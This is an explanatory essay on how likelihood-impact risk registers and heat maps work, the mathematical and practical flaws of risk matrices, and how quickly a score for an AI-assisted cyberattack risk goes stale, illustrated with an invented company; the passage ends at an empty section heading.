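# Can likelihood-impact risk registers handle fast-moving AI capability risks?

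## How does a likelihood-impact risk register work, and who asks for one?

A risk register is a list of an organisation's risks, each with an owner, a score, controls and a review date. Organisations keep registers for the whole company, for single departments and for individual projects, usually in a spreadsheet or database. The score normally combines how likely an event is judged to be with how much harm it would do, which risk managers call its impact or consequence. To compare risks at a glance, the organisation plots them on a risk matrix, or heat map, which is a grid of likelihood bands against impact bands with cells coloured green, amber or red. A band is one step on either scale, such as "unlikely, 2 to 10% a year". IEC 31010, the International Electrotechnical Commission's catalogue of risk assessment techniques, describes the matrix as the most common way to report the size of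 a risk. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021) reproduces the 2019 edition unaltered.

A score of this kind is a judgement that somebody made on a particular day. For many risks the date hardly matters. The chance of a warehouse fire, for example, is much the same in December as in January. But when a risk depends on what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, its likelihood can change whenever a developer releases a stronger model. A score is stale if it no longer matches the risk because conditions have changed since somebody set it. Whether a register can cope with AI capability risks depends partly on how people use it and partly on the guidance behind it.

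### From a description to a coloured cell

A risk register starts with a description of each risk. IEC 31010 recommends keeping the risk, meaning the potential effects of what might happen, separate from its sources (how or why it might happen) and from the controls that might fail. A control is any measure that maintains or modifies a risk, such as a lock, an approval rule or a policy on software updates. People often confuse these, and the wording affects the priority the risk receives. A company that enters "cyberattack" as one row will give it a higher likelihood than it would give any single row if it listed twenty kinds of attack separately.

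Consider an invented company whose register contains the row "an attacker using AI exploits an unpatched flaw". An unpatched flaw is a weakness in software that the company has not yet repaired. All the figures that follow are invented too. The company rates its risks on two five-step scales:

| Band | Likelihood per year | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 2% | under $100,000 |
| 2 | 2 to 10% | $100,000 to $1m |
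| 3 | 10 to 30% | $1m to $10m |
| 4 | 30 to 70% | $10m to $100m |
| 5 | over 70% | over $100m |

The owner of the row, the head of security, puts the chance of such an attack at 4% a year and the loss at $5m. That gives likelihood band 2 and impact band 3, and the company multiplies the two band numbers: 2 × 3 = 6. Scores of 1 to 5 are green, 6 to 12 amber and 15 to 25 red (no two bands multiply to 13 or 14). The row is therefore amber, in the cell shown in bold:

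| Likelihood band | Impact 1 | Impact 2 | Impact 3 | Impact 4 | Impact 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 green | 10 amber | 15 red | 20 red | 25 red |
| 4 | 4 green | 8 amber | 12 amber | 16 red | 20 red |
| 3 | 3 green | 6 amber | 9 amber | 12 amber | 15 red |
| 2 | 2 green | 4 green | **6 amber** | 8 amber | 10 amber |
| 1 | 1 green | 2 green | 3 green | 4 green | 5 green |

Both estimates describe residual risk, the risk left after existing controls are counted. *Risk Assessment in Practice* (Curtis and Carey, 2012) reports that some organisations use the term for today's level of risk with controls working, while others use it for the level they expect once planned measures are in place. Curtis and Carey wrote the paper at the accounting firm Deloitte for the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which five American accounting, finance and auditing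 associations fund. The invented company uses the first meaning. Under the second, the same 4% would describe the risk expected after planned measures, so readers need to know which meaning a register uses.

A colour affects decisions only once it has a rule attached, such as which level of management must be told of the risk. In the invented company, a green risk stays with its owner, an amber one needs a treatment plan and a red one goes to the board. Treatment means accepting the risk, reducing it, sharing it (with an insurer, say) or avoiding it by giving up the activity. The head of security might decide to install software fixes faster, then estimate likelihood and impact again and move the row if the bands have changed.

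After that, the company reviews the row each January, and nothing in it prompts anyone to look at the 4% sooner. IEC 31010 suggests that a register can usefully include early warning signs that an event may be about to occur. Risk managers would call such a sign an indicator, or "key risk indicator", meaning a measurable sign that a risk is rising or falling. One example is the average number of days the company takes to install an urgent fix. An indicator becomes much more useful with a trigger, which is a value of the indicator, or an event, that starts an action agreed in advance. How early the trigger must come depends on the lead time, the time needed to put a safeguard in place once the decision is taken. The invented row is typical of the form in having neither an indicator nor a trigger.

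### Capability risks, for those who build models and those who do not

The row describes a capability risk, meaning a risk whose likelihood or impact depends on what AI systems can do. A better model may find the flaw faster, or it may enable someone to carry out an attack they couldn't have managed alone. The 4% could therefore go out of date even if the company's own software didn't change.

The developer of a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available, can learn a good deal about the model before outsiders do. It runs evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and it chooses whether to release the model, to whom and with which safeguards. A row in its register might be "a customer uses our model to break into someone else's network". The likelihood depends on the model's skill, how many customers try and how well the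 safeguards hold, and the developer has at least some evidence on each. The developer can also set limits without using a matrix. A capability threshold is a level of model capability that calls for stated safeguards or decisions once a model reaches it, and a risk threshold is a limit stated as an acceptable likelihood of a given harm.

The invented company builds no such models. It may hear of a new model on release day, or learn what the model can do only after an attacker has used it. It has no say over the release and can act only on its own systems, by repairing flaws quickly, separating its networks and keeping working backups.

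Its evidence is also weaker. Curtis and Carey list the usual sources for estimating likelihood: audit reports, insurance claims, the organisation's own records of losses and near misses, and published research on the industry. They add that users must judge whether such data is still relevant under current and projected conditions. That caution applies to nearly all the data for the invented row, because past claims and incident counts come from attackers who had weaker tools. Developers face the same problem because attackers can use a rival's model against them, so a developer's register needs rows of both kinds.

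### What ISO 31000 and IEC 31010 contain

The general international guidance on risk management is ISO 31000, *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization. It does not require a matrix, and any organisation may customise the process to its own circumstances. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and likelihood as the chance of something happening, which people may judge subjectively or measure, and may express in general terms or as a probability or frequency. Both a five-band scale and a full probability estimate fit these definitions.

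The ISO 31000 principle most relevant to AI is that risk management should be "dynamic". Risks can emerge, change or disappear as an organisation's context changes, and ISO expects risk managers to anticipate, detect and respond to those changes "in an appropriate and timely manner". The clause on risk analysis lists time-related factors and volatility among the matters to consider. The process also includes planned ongoing monitoring and periodic review.

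Following this strictly would rule out leaving the AI-attack row unreviewed for a year while stronger models appear. But the guidelines set no review interval and don't define "timely", so one company could review the row monthly and another yearly, and both could claim to follow them. ISO's catalogue lists the current edition as "to be revised" (ISO, 2018), so a new edition may be more specific.

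The standard IEC 31010 describes the likelihood-impact matrix as a common screening tool, used for instance to decide which of many risks should go to a higher level of management. It also presents the matrix as an option when there is too little data for detailed analysis or the matter is too small to need it. The standard lists four strengths: the matrix is relatively easy to use, ranks risks quickly, gives a clear picture, and allows comparison between different types of consequence, such as money and injuries.

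The technique's own reference text lists more limitations than strengths for the matrix. Designing a valid matrix takes expertise. Different people often give very different ratings to the same risk, which leaves the result open to manipulation. The user must pick one indicative consequence even when an event could have a range of outcomes, and the rating depends on that choice. Users also can't add ratings together to learn whether several low risks amount to a medium one. Analysts have separately found mathematical faults in matrices. For risks with a range of outcomes, the reference text points to another format, a curve showing the probability that the loss will stay below each value.

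The invented matrix follows only some of the design advice in the same pages. Each step on both scales should generally be about ten times the one before. The impact bands meet this rule, rising from $100,000 to $100m. The boundaries of the likelihood bands are 2, 10, 30 and 70%, so most of the scale covers fairly common events, and everything rarer than 2% a year shares a single band. The lowest likelihood step should also be acceptable even for the worst consequence, since otherwise no activity with that consequence could ever be tolerable. In the invented matrix, the cell for likelihood 1 and impact 5 scores 5 and is green, so the company has accepted a yearly chance of almost 2% of losing more than $100m. Its directors might object if the risk were described to them that way.

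The user must choose the consequence first and then estimate the likelihood of that consequence, which can be much lower than the likelihood of the event. In the invented row, the 4% has to be the chance of an AI-assisted break-in that causes a loss of about $5m. The chance of any AI-assisted break-in would be higher, and a better model could raise one of these chances far more than the other.

None of the limitations listed for the matrix concerns a likelihood that changes after someone has rated it. The drafters do warn that keeping a register up to date takes considerable effort, but their examples are adding new risks, deleting those that no longer exist and listing finished treatments as current controls. They don't mention re-estimating the likelihood of a risk already on the register. Including the matrix in the catalogue also doesn't endorse it. BSI, the British standards body, notes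 that the text makes no recommendation about how well any technique works in a given circumstance.

### COSO, heat maps and speed of onset

Accountants and auditors have their own reference, COSO's framework for enterprise risk management, a set of principles last revised in 2017. In COSO's overview, principle 11 is that the organisation "assesses the severity of risk" and principle 12 is that it ranks risks as a basis for choosing responses. Neither principle mentions a matrix. *Enabling Organizational Agility in an Age of Speed and Disruption* (Walker, 2022) also lists assessing substantial change among the framework's principles. Heat maps are a way to apply the principles, and James R. Martin's summary of the draft that COSO published for comment in 2016 lists them under the assessment of severity.

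*From Guidance to Action* (Luttenton, Samp and Stone, 2026) quotes two passages of the 2017 framework that are hard to reconcile with a single score reviewed yearly. According to the first, a risk may have a range of possible impacts. In the second, the organisation tries to identify "triggers that will prompt a reassessment of severity". The invented row has one impact figure and no trigger, so its owner has departed from the framework on both points while still using registers and heat maps.

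The 2012 paper by Curtis and Carey is far more practical, and a reader could build a heat map from it in an afternoon. It has sample five-step scales for likelihood and impact, a coloured grid and a worked case in which a company assesses 60 risks, finds 12 in the top category and sends those to its executives and board. The paper also warns that ratings in a qualitative assessment are labels and do not suit arithmetic, although some organisations multiply them to get a preliminary ranking. The invented company ignored this warning when it multiplied its ratings to get a score of 6.

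Curtis and Carey thought that likelihood and impact alone gave an incomplete picture, partly because unlikely events often arrive very fast. They therefore described two more scales, one for vulnerability and one for speed of onset, or velocity, which is the time between an event and the moment the company first feels its effects. The speed scale runs from 1, for more than a year, to 5, for instant or nearly instant. In their example, a supply chain disruption rates 4 and new substitute products rate 1. The size of each dot on the heat map shows a risk's speed of onset, and managers may rank a risk higher because of its speed.

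Speed of onset measures how quickly an event does its damage once it has begun, not how quickly its likelihood is changing, so it doesn't address fast-moving AI risks. An attack on the invented company might stop its systems within minutes, and would therefore be rated 5. If the latest AI model tripled the chance of an attack, the rating would still be 5.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Curtis and Carey write that some risks, such as certain market and production risks, are dynamic and need continual monitoring and assessment. Others are more static and need only periodic reassessment, provided that monitoring can raise an alert if circumstances change. If the invented company had sorted its rows this way, it would have taken the AI-attack row out of the January cycle at the start.

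### What the AI-specific texts carry over

Several bodies have since written risk guidance for AI, and most of it keeps the older structure. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023 and adopted by European standards bodies as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), follows ISO 31000 clause by clause. Many of its sections say only that the earlier guidance applies. It does recognise that AI systems can bring "changes in the likelihood of existing risks". It also warns that historical information about AI can be limited and that expectations about the future can change quickly, and both problems apply to the 4%.

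The document calls dynamic risk management particularly important for AI because AI systems keep changing through learning and refinement, and because customers' expectations and the law can shift fast. Progress in other people's models is not among its reasons. The document covers organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI, so on a plain reading it excludes a company that is only a potential target of an attacker's AI. The inventory of AI systems it recommends would not include the attacker's model. The closest match to the invented row is "technology trends and advancements" in AI, which appears in a table of external factors to consider.

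ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for managing AI, and auditors can certify an organisation against them. The organisation must assess its AI risks, including their consequences and, where applicable, their realistic likelihood, at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. It chooses the intervals and the method, and a matrix is optional.

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. A likelihood-impact register combines the same two factors, but the framework does not use the register's grid. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how much of the framework's early work concerns context, as it asks organisations to set out why they are developing a system, who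 has a stake in it and which features of its setting will matter.

Ziosi and colleagues doubt that this inherited approach suits the newest models. They say ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for a particular task, and were largely written before general-purpose models arrived. The maker of a narrow system can write down and assess its intended use, but a frontier model's abilities vary with the instructions it receives, the tools people connect to it and the products they build on it. Ziosi and colleagues also find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. A misuse that a developer has not thought of will be missing from its register and so will not be scored.

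The newest of the official texts is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories can use a risk matrix, a risk score or a probability distribution to state a risk, even for their most capable models. The Code combines these estimates with a safety margin.

### How much of the blame belongs to the standards

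Some of those who drafted the main texts now criticise registers themselves. In May 2026, COSO (2026) released a paper by Luttenton and colleagues that describes much current practice as "scoring theater" in one of its headings. They write that organisations under time pressure reduce an assessment to likelihood times impact and a heat map. That product approximates the average loss, but board decisions often depend on tail risk (the risk of rare losses far larger than the usual ones) and on how fast conditions can change. Because no manager wants to own a high score, the discussion turns into bargaining to move a risk out of the heat map's top corner.

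COSO and the accounting firm Crowe surveyed risk leaders and practitioners. Only 7% reported that their risk programme was fully integrated into strategy decisions, and 54% said that people mostly saw it as a compliance or assurance function. Only 20% reported high psychological safety in leadership discussions, meaning that people feel able to voice doubts. These responses are perceptions. They indicate that many registers have little influence on decisions, but they don't show that the scores in them are wrong or out of date.

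Where speed is concerned, the January review, the single loss figure and the missing trigger are company habits. None of the texts calls for them, and ISO 31000 and the 2017 COSO framework both favor the opposite approach. Most criticism of companies' registers therefore applies to how companies keep them rather than to the texts.

The drafters still share some of the blame. They ask for timeliness but don't explain how to tell when a score is overdue for an update. The only measure of speed in the 2012 paper is the wrong one for a risk whose likelihood is changing. Curtis and Carey surrounded their sample grid with sensible cautions, but the grid is much easier to copy than the cautions. The AI-specific texts focus on the AI an organisation builds or uses, so they give the least help to a company threatened by somebody else's model.

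The invented company would follow every one of these documents more closely if it added a trigger to its row. If it left the row alone until January, though, an auditor would struggle to name a rule it had broken, unless it had signed up to ISO/IEC 42001. This leaves aside any reporting dates set by law.

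## What goes wrong with a risk matrix even when risks hold still?

Even if the invented company reviewed its AI-attack row every morning and kept the 4% up to date, its risk matrix could still put its risks in the wrong order. This can happen because the company converts each risk's likelihood and impact estimates into band numbers, then ranks the risks by those numbers alone. The problem affects fires and floods as much as AI attacks.

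In another invented example, risk A has an 11% chance a year of costing the company $1.1m, and risk B has a 9% chance of costing it $9.9m. On the company's scales, both fall in impact band 3, but A falls in likelihood band 3 and B in band 2, so A scores 9 and B scores 6. The usual measure for comparing such risks is expected loss, the probability multiplied by the loss, which gives the average yearly cost over the long run. A's expected loss is $0.12m and B's is $0.89m, so B ranks lower even though its expected loss is about seven times larger. Directors who especially dislike big losses would worry about B even more than the sevenfold gap suggests.

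A and B are both amber, but with other figures the matrix can give the more serious colour to the risk with the smaller expected loss. A 71% chance of losing $1.1m scores 15, so it is red and goes to the board, although its expected loss is $0.78m. A 1.9% chance of losing $90m scores 4, so it is green and stays with its owner, although its expected loss is $1.7m, more than double that of the red risk.

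### Cox's four limitations

Much of the later criticism builds on *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), a mathematical study that lists four limitations. The first is poor resolution. With a typical matrix, a user can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. Very different risks can share a cell, which Cox calls range compression. For example, the cell that holds the AI-attack row covers both a 2% chance of losing $1m and a 10% chance of losing $10m. Both score 6, although the expected loss from the second is fifty times that from the first.

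The second limitation, which A and B illustrate, is that users can give a higher rating to a smaller risk. Eight to Late's 2009 blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains why. On a chart of likelihood against impact, all the risks with the same expected loss lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because a larger loss needs a smaller probability to give the same product. The edges of the cells run straight up and straight across, so a curve of equal risk has to cut through cells. Wherever two neighbouring cells have different ratings, some risks in the higher-rated cell are therefore smaller than some in the lower-rated one, however the grid is drawn.

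Cox then set a more modest condition, that every red risk should be larger than every green one. He added two more. A risk whose likelihood and impact rise steadily should never go from green to red without passing through a colour in between, and risks of equal size should share a colour at the extremes. From these he proved that every cell in the lowest likelihood row and the lowest impact column must be green, and that no cell in the next row or column can be red. For a three-colour matrix with three or four bands a side, this leaves only one colour scheme. The invented matrix has five bands a side and obeys both rules about cell colours. But because its band edges are unsuitable, it still rates some green risks as smaller than red ones that they exceed, as the 71% and 1.9% risks show.

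The error also occurs with published scales. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox that uses MIL-STD-882C, an American military safety standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency band. A user would rate the first leak medium because each spill is negligible, and the second high because each spill is marginal or critical. But the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

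Cox's third limitation is that a company can't use the categories to spend its money well. Suppose the invented company can afford a $100,000-a-year control for either A or B, but not both, and the control would halve the likelihood of whichever risk it is applied to. Applied to A, it would save about $60,000 a year on average, which is less than it costs. Applied to B, it would save about $450,000. But the register ranks A first, and choosing A would also look better on the register afterwards. A's likelihood would fall from 11% to 5.5% and its score from 9 to 6, whereas B's likelihood would fall from 9% to 4.5% and its score would stay at 6. A manager whose bonus depended on lower scores would have a reason to pick A.

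The fourth is ambiguity, which IEC 31010 also lists. Ratings vary with the user and with the consequence the user has in mind. Cox adds that two users may give opposite ratings to the same risk. Likelihood estimates are also unreliable. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011), a US Naval Postgraduate School paper, reports research in which people treated probabilities of up to about 5% as zero. The 4% in the AI-attack row is within that range.

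### Doing worse than chance

Cox's most quoted finding is that a matrix can be literally "worse than useless" when likelihood and impact are negatively correlated, meaning that one tends to be low where the other is high. Most company registers probably fit this pattern, because minor incidents are common and severe ones rare. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) point out in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* that this is partly because organisations have already worked to prevent the severe ones.

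Cox's example is a small matrix with two likelihood bands and two impact bands. The cell where both are low is green, the cell where both are high is red and the two mixed cells are amber. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 with the boundary at 0.5, and likelihood and impact always add up to 0.75. A risk with likelihood 0.65 and impact 0.10 is then amber, and the product of the two is 0.065. A risk with likelihood 0.35 and impact 0.40 is green, and its product is 0.14. Under this constraint, every green risk has a product of at least 0.125 and every amber risk has a smaller one. A manager who always treated the amber risk before the green one would therefore be wrong every time, while one who tossed a coin would be right about half the time.

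Vatanpour and colleagues tested whether this happens with real hazards, using estimates of how common twelve blood-borne infections were in Canada between 1987 and 1996, mostly among blood donors. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated, with a rank correlation of −0.81. They placed the infections on a matrix based on criteria from Britain's National Health Service, using scales on which each step was ten times the last. The colours agreed with the calculated risks. Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, and TT virus, rated low, had 3. Resolution was still poor, as the low category included risks from 0.003 to 3.

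They found a reversal only after adding four artificial infections generated from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated medium, although their calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5 were well below that of the TT virus, which was rated low. The team concluded that the theoretical worry was valid but limited in practice. However, the test was lenient because it had only twelve hazards, none of them rated high, and its tenfold steps suited data that spanned six orders of magnitude. The invented company's likelihood bands are much cruder.

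### Multiplying band numbers

The score has a separate fault, which is the reason for Curtis and Carey's warning against arithmetic with ratings. Band numbers form an ordinal scale, which gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. Second place comes after first, but the gap could be a second or an hour, and multiplying a runner's place in one race by their place in another wouldn't give a meaningful quantity. Krisper relies on the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales, in which multiplication makes sense only for ratio scales such as weight, distance and probability. An 8% chance is twice a 4% chance, but likelihood band 4 is not twice band 2, because the company could have labelled its bands 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 without changing their order.

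If the labels are arbitrary, so is a ranking that depends on them. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel show this in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014) with an example adapted from a published drilling case. Fluid losses in one section of a well could lead to three outcomes, which the user rates on six-step scales. Most companies give the worst band the highest number, but some give it a 1, so the outcome with the lowest product is the most urgent.

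| Outcome | Chance | Loss | Score if 6 is worst | Rank | Score if 1 is worst | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $1m to $5m | 5 × 4 = 20 | 1 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $5m to $20m | 3 × 5 = 15 | 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 3 |
| Blowout | 5% | over $20m | 2 × 6 = 12 | 3 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 1 |

The blowout moves from last to first although the well, the chances and the losses are all the same.

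Adding the band numbers doesn't solve this, since addition is undefined for ordinal scales too. Talbot (2017), a security risk practitioner who defends matrices in *What's right with risk matrices?*, adds the numbers and says that multiplying them would give the same ranking. On the invented matrix, the two methods can give different rankings. A risk in likelihood band 5 and impact band 1 ranks below the AI-attack row when the company multiplies (5 against 6) and above it when the company adds (6 against 5).

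### Thirty papers from the oil industry

Thomas and colleagues also looked at how people use matrices in practice. They searched the online library of the Society of Petroleum Engineers and found 527 papers. They dropped those from before 2000, kept the ones that both recommended matrices as a best practice and showed one in use, and then removed papers that repeated the same example, which left 30. These papers hardly discuss drawbacks or alternatives, as one would expect when they were chosen for recommending matrices. The faults in the matrices themselves are better evidence, since the selection did not favour badly built ones.

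The matrices in all 30 papers broke at least one of Cox's rules for consistency. In eight of them, a risk in a yellow cell could have a higher expected loss than risks in red cells. Definitions varied even within this one industry. "Frequent" meant more than once a year in one paper and more than once in ten years in another, so two engineers could both call a failure frequent while thinking of rates ten times apart.

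Six of the papers listed enough outcomes for Thomas and colleagues to see which bands people had chosen. About 83% of the likelihood scores were in the middle of the scale, compared with 52% of the consequence scores. An even spread on a five-step scale would put 60% in the middle three bands, so likelihood scores seem to bunch there but consequence scores don't. Thomas and colleagues attribute the bunching to a known reluctance to choose extreme values. Another possible reason is that people seldom register risks that are almost certain or almost impossible. *Risk matrix input data biases*, a statistical study of matrices from industry, found the same clustering in likelihood scores. It also found that people systematically rated consequences too high.

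No accepted rule fixes where one band of a risk matrix ends and the next begins, so Thomas and colleagues varied the edges in the drilling example. They kept the lowest likelihood band at up to 1% and set the top of each higher band at a fixed multiple of the top of the one below. Loss of well control ranked first with a multiple of 2.15, last with 2.20 and second with 2.25. Few risk managers could explain choosing one of these multiples over another.

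The other fault is distortion, which Thomas and colleagues measured with the lie factor, a measure the statistician Edward Tufte used to judge misleading charts. For a matrix, it is the proportional change in the real quantity divided by the proportional change in the score. In the invented matrix, the middle of impact band 2 is $0.55m and the middle of band 3 is $5.5m. The loss rises by 900% while the band number rises by 50%, so the lie factor is 18. Thomas and colleagues calculated the factor for nine papers. It was above 1 on at least one axis in all nine, and the highest value was 5,935. They had to assume an upper limit for the open-ended top bands, which made the distortion look smaller than it was.

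Thomas and colleagues therefore concluded that nobody should use matrices for decisions of any consequence. They compared insisting on a ready alternative before giving up matrices to insisting on one before giving up bloodletting. They conceded in a footnote that a matrix may be better than doing nothing, because any method that gets people discussing risks will help.

### How people read the grid

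The faults described so far would exist even if every reader understood a matrix perfectly. Until recently, hardly anyone had tested how well readers understand them. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two randomised online experiments modelled on the UK National Risk Register, the British government's public list of threats to the country. The register sorts likelihood into five bands running from under 0.2% to over 25%, each covering chances about five times higher than the last. The researchers recruited adults to match the UK population by age and sex, and published their hypotheses in advance.

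In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw two invented flood risks presented in one of four formats: a standard matrix with rectangular cells, one with square cells, one whose cells grew larger towards the high end, or a short paragraph of text. They answered eight simple questions, such as which risk was more likely, and 18 harder ones that depended on understanding that the steps on the scales were unequal. Most people got the simple questions right. On the harder ones, the average score was 7.60 out of 18 with the standard matrix and 7.21 with text, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than text, averaging 7.75, and the gain was small.

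The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels on the axes. Some people saw the bands numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. All participants could read that each step was five times the last, but only the second numbering showed this on the axes. The average score on the harder questions was 7.61 with the ordinary numbering and 10.39 with the steeper one, by far the largest effect in the two experiments. The effect remained when the researchers left out questions that people could answer just by reading the labels. On easy and hard questions together, the standard matrix beat the text this time, by 13.99 to 12.90 out of 24.

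People who use matrices at work might do better. Only a minority of the participants had come across one before, and Sutherland and colleagues found signs that this group coped relatively well with the standard format. But training does not fully protect against misreading. In a survey they cite, 56% of professional ecologists correctly read graphs with logarithmic scales, against 93% for ordinary ones. The experiments also showed only one or two risks at a time, far fewer than a company's heat map, and did not test colour. The clearest lesson from them for a company like the invented one is that numbering unequal bands from 1 to 5 encourages people to read the steps as equal.

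### What people take "unlikely" to mean

Many registers use words where the invented company uses percentages, and words are even harder to interpret consistently. The evidence comes mainly from research on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which publishes a fixed meaning for each probability term. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, asked people to read sentences from the 2007 report and put a number on each term. Their answers departed significantly from the official meanings, even when they had the definitions in front of them. For "very likely", which the IPCC defines as more than 90%, answers ranged from 43% to 99%, according to Thomas and colleagues' account of the experiment.

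Budescu (2016) told an IPCC meeting that in every sample the public had read probability statements as much closer to 50% than the authors intended. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reported an average public reading of 41% for "very unlikely", a term that officially means under 10%. The pattern held in a study covering 25 countries. If directors read a register in the same way, they will think its rare risks are more likely, and its near-certain ones less likely, than the owners meant.

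Official vocabularies also define the same word differently. "Unlikely" means under 33% to the IPCC and 2 to 10% a year on the invented company's scale. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) found that organisations' dictionaries of such terms vary greatly and that few have been tested empirically. The remedy is fairly easy. Readers understood the IPCC's statements much better when the number appeared beside the word in the sentence, and Ho and colleagues improved understanding in both climate science and intelligence analysis with vocabularies based on how people actually use the terms. These studies tested how well readers understood single statements, not how far two managers would differ in choosing a band for the same risk.

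### The defence of the matrix

Critics have faulted risk matrices for years, but most companies still use them. Hopkinson (2021), in *The Risk Opportunity Risk Matrix Paradox*, calls the continued use of a technique with so many known faults a paradox, and cites the project-risk specialists Chapman and Ward, who think the matrix should be scrapped. Cox concluded more mildly that people should use matrices with caution, and only with careful explanations of the judgements embedded in them. Vatanpour and colleagues similarly think a matrix exercise can start a valuable discussion among staff about what might go wrong, as long as the result only informs the decision. Sutherland and colleagues count Duijm's 2015 recommendations on the use and design of matrices among the theoretical critiques, though offering such advice suggests that Duijm still sees a use for the tool.

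Practitioners defend matrices more warmly. Talbot values them for promoting robust discussion, keeping a workshop on track and giving some consistency to priorities. In his main example, a group rates the risk of a minor injury from a leaking kitchen pipe as unlikely, then checks the incident reports, finds more than seven cases in ten years and raises the rating. According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, when Reidar Bratvold presented the oil-industry findings in 2013, some in the audience objected that matrices were good communication tools despite their flaws. Bratvold replied that matrices lead to the wrong conversation.

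Talbot accepts all of Cox's points but replies that any tool can give identical ratings to different risks, and that most of the flaws exist only when people use a matrix on its own. The first reply fails for risks like A and B. The company already had two numbers for each, and multiplying them would have ranked B first, so the matrix lost information its users had. The reply is stronger where nobody has a defensible estimate, because there is less information to lose. The second reply weakens the case for ranking risks with a matrix, because the tools Talbot wants alongside it include the expected monetary value of each treatment, or an equivalent comparison of costs and benefits. A company that calculated this would find that B should get the money, and would no longer need the matrix to rank the two. Talbot adds two limitations to Cox's list, the lack of any time frame and the difficulty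 of showing risks that can change almost overnight.

There is very little evidence that matrices improve decisions. Cox found little rigorous research on the question in 2008, and Thomas and colleagues knew of no published study showing an improvement when they wrote. The closest support comes from Sutherland and colleagues' second experiment, where a matrix had a modest advantage over a paragraph of text, but it measured understanding among members of the public rather than their decisions. The critics rely on mathematics and worked examples, and have not shown that organisations with matrices suffer larger losses than those without. A direct test would give one group of managers a matrix and another the underlying estimates, and compare which risks each group paid to reduce.

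## How quickly does a score go stale when new models keep arriving?

The comparison of risks A and B assumed that each chance was fixed. Suppose that in January the head of security correctly rates the AI-attack row at 4% a year, and the true figure starts to climb the next day. The register's error by the following January depends on the time between reviews and on the doubling time, which is how long the true figure takes to double.

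### The size of the error

If a risk's yearly frequency is f on the day of a review and doubles every T months, the true frequency after t months is f × 2^(t/T), while the register still shows f. With D months between reviews, the recorded frequency is too low by a factor of 2^(D/T) just before the next review.

An attack can come on any day, so the average over the period matters as well as the final figure. To find it, integrate the growing frequency over the whole period and divide by D. If k stands for D/T, the number of doublings between reviews, the result is:

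average frequency = f × (2^k − 1) / (k ln 2)

Here ln 2 is about 0.693. Both errors depend only on k, so a yearly review of a risk that doubles every four months gives the same errors as a quarterly review of one that doubles every month.

Nobody has measured how fast the risk in the invented row grows, so this example assumes that its frequency doubles every four months. With yearly reviews, k is 3. The true frequency passes 10%, the top of its likelihood band, after about 5.3 months. After twelve months it reaches 32%, eight times the scored value. It averages 13.5% over the year, or 3.37 times the scored value. At $5m per attack, the expected loss for the year is about $0.67m, compared with $0.2m under the January estimate.

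Updating the row every day would correct the 4% but would hardly change what the directors see. The row would move from likelihood band 2 to band 3 in June and to band 4 just before the year ended. Its score would rise from 6 to 9 and then to 12, all of which are amber. Because the loss is in impact band 3, the row would turn red only when the frequency passed 70%, which would take about 16.5 months. A board that hears only about red risks would therefore not be told about an eightfold increase.

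Even larger increases can occur within the lowest band. A 0.01% annual risk of losing over $100m could double every four months for two and a half years and still be rated green.

These percentages are frequencies, or average numbers of attacks per year, which are slightly higher than the chance of at least one attack. A frequency of 32% corresponds to a chance of about 27%, which falls in band 3. If the register used that chance instead, the row would end the year with a score of 9, still amber.

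### Slower growth and sudden jumps

The result depends heavily on the four-month figure, so the table compares it with slower growth and with a single eightfold jump of the kind a powerful new hacking tool might cause. Every row starts at 4% in January.

| How the frequency changes | Leaves its band after | After 12 months | Average over the year | Score after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 4 months | 5.3 months | 32% | 13.5% | 12 |
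| Doubles every 7 months | 9.3 months | 13.1% | 7.7% | 9 |
| Doubles every 12 months | more than a year | 8% | 5.8% | 6 |
| Jumps eightfold after 2 months | 2 months | 32% | 27.3% | 12 |
| Jumps eightfold after 10 months | 10 months | 32% | 8.7% | 12 |

If the risk doubles only once a year, a yearly review is tolerable. The January figure is then half the true one by December, but few people can estimate a 4% chance to within a factor of two anyway. Jumps are harder to plan for because the expected loss depends so much on when they happen. The risk reaches 32% in both of the last two rows, but the company's expected loss for the year is about three times as high with the early jump.

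### How fast capability is moving

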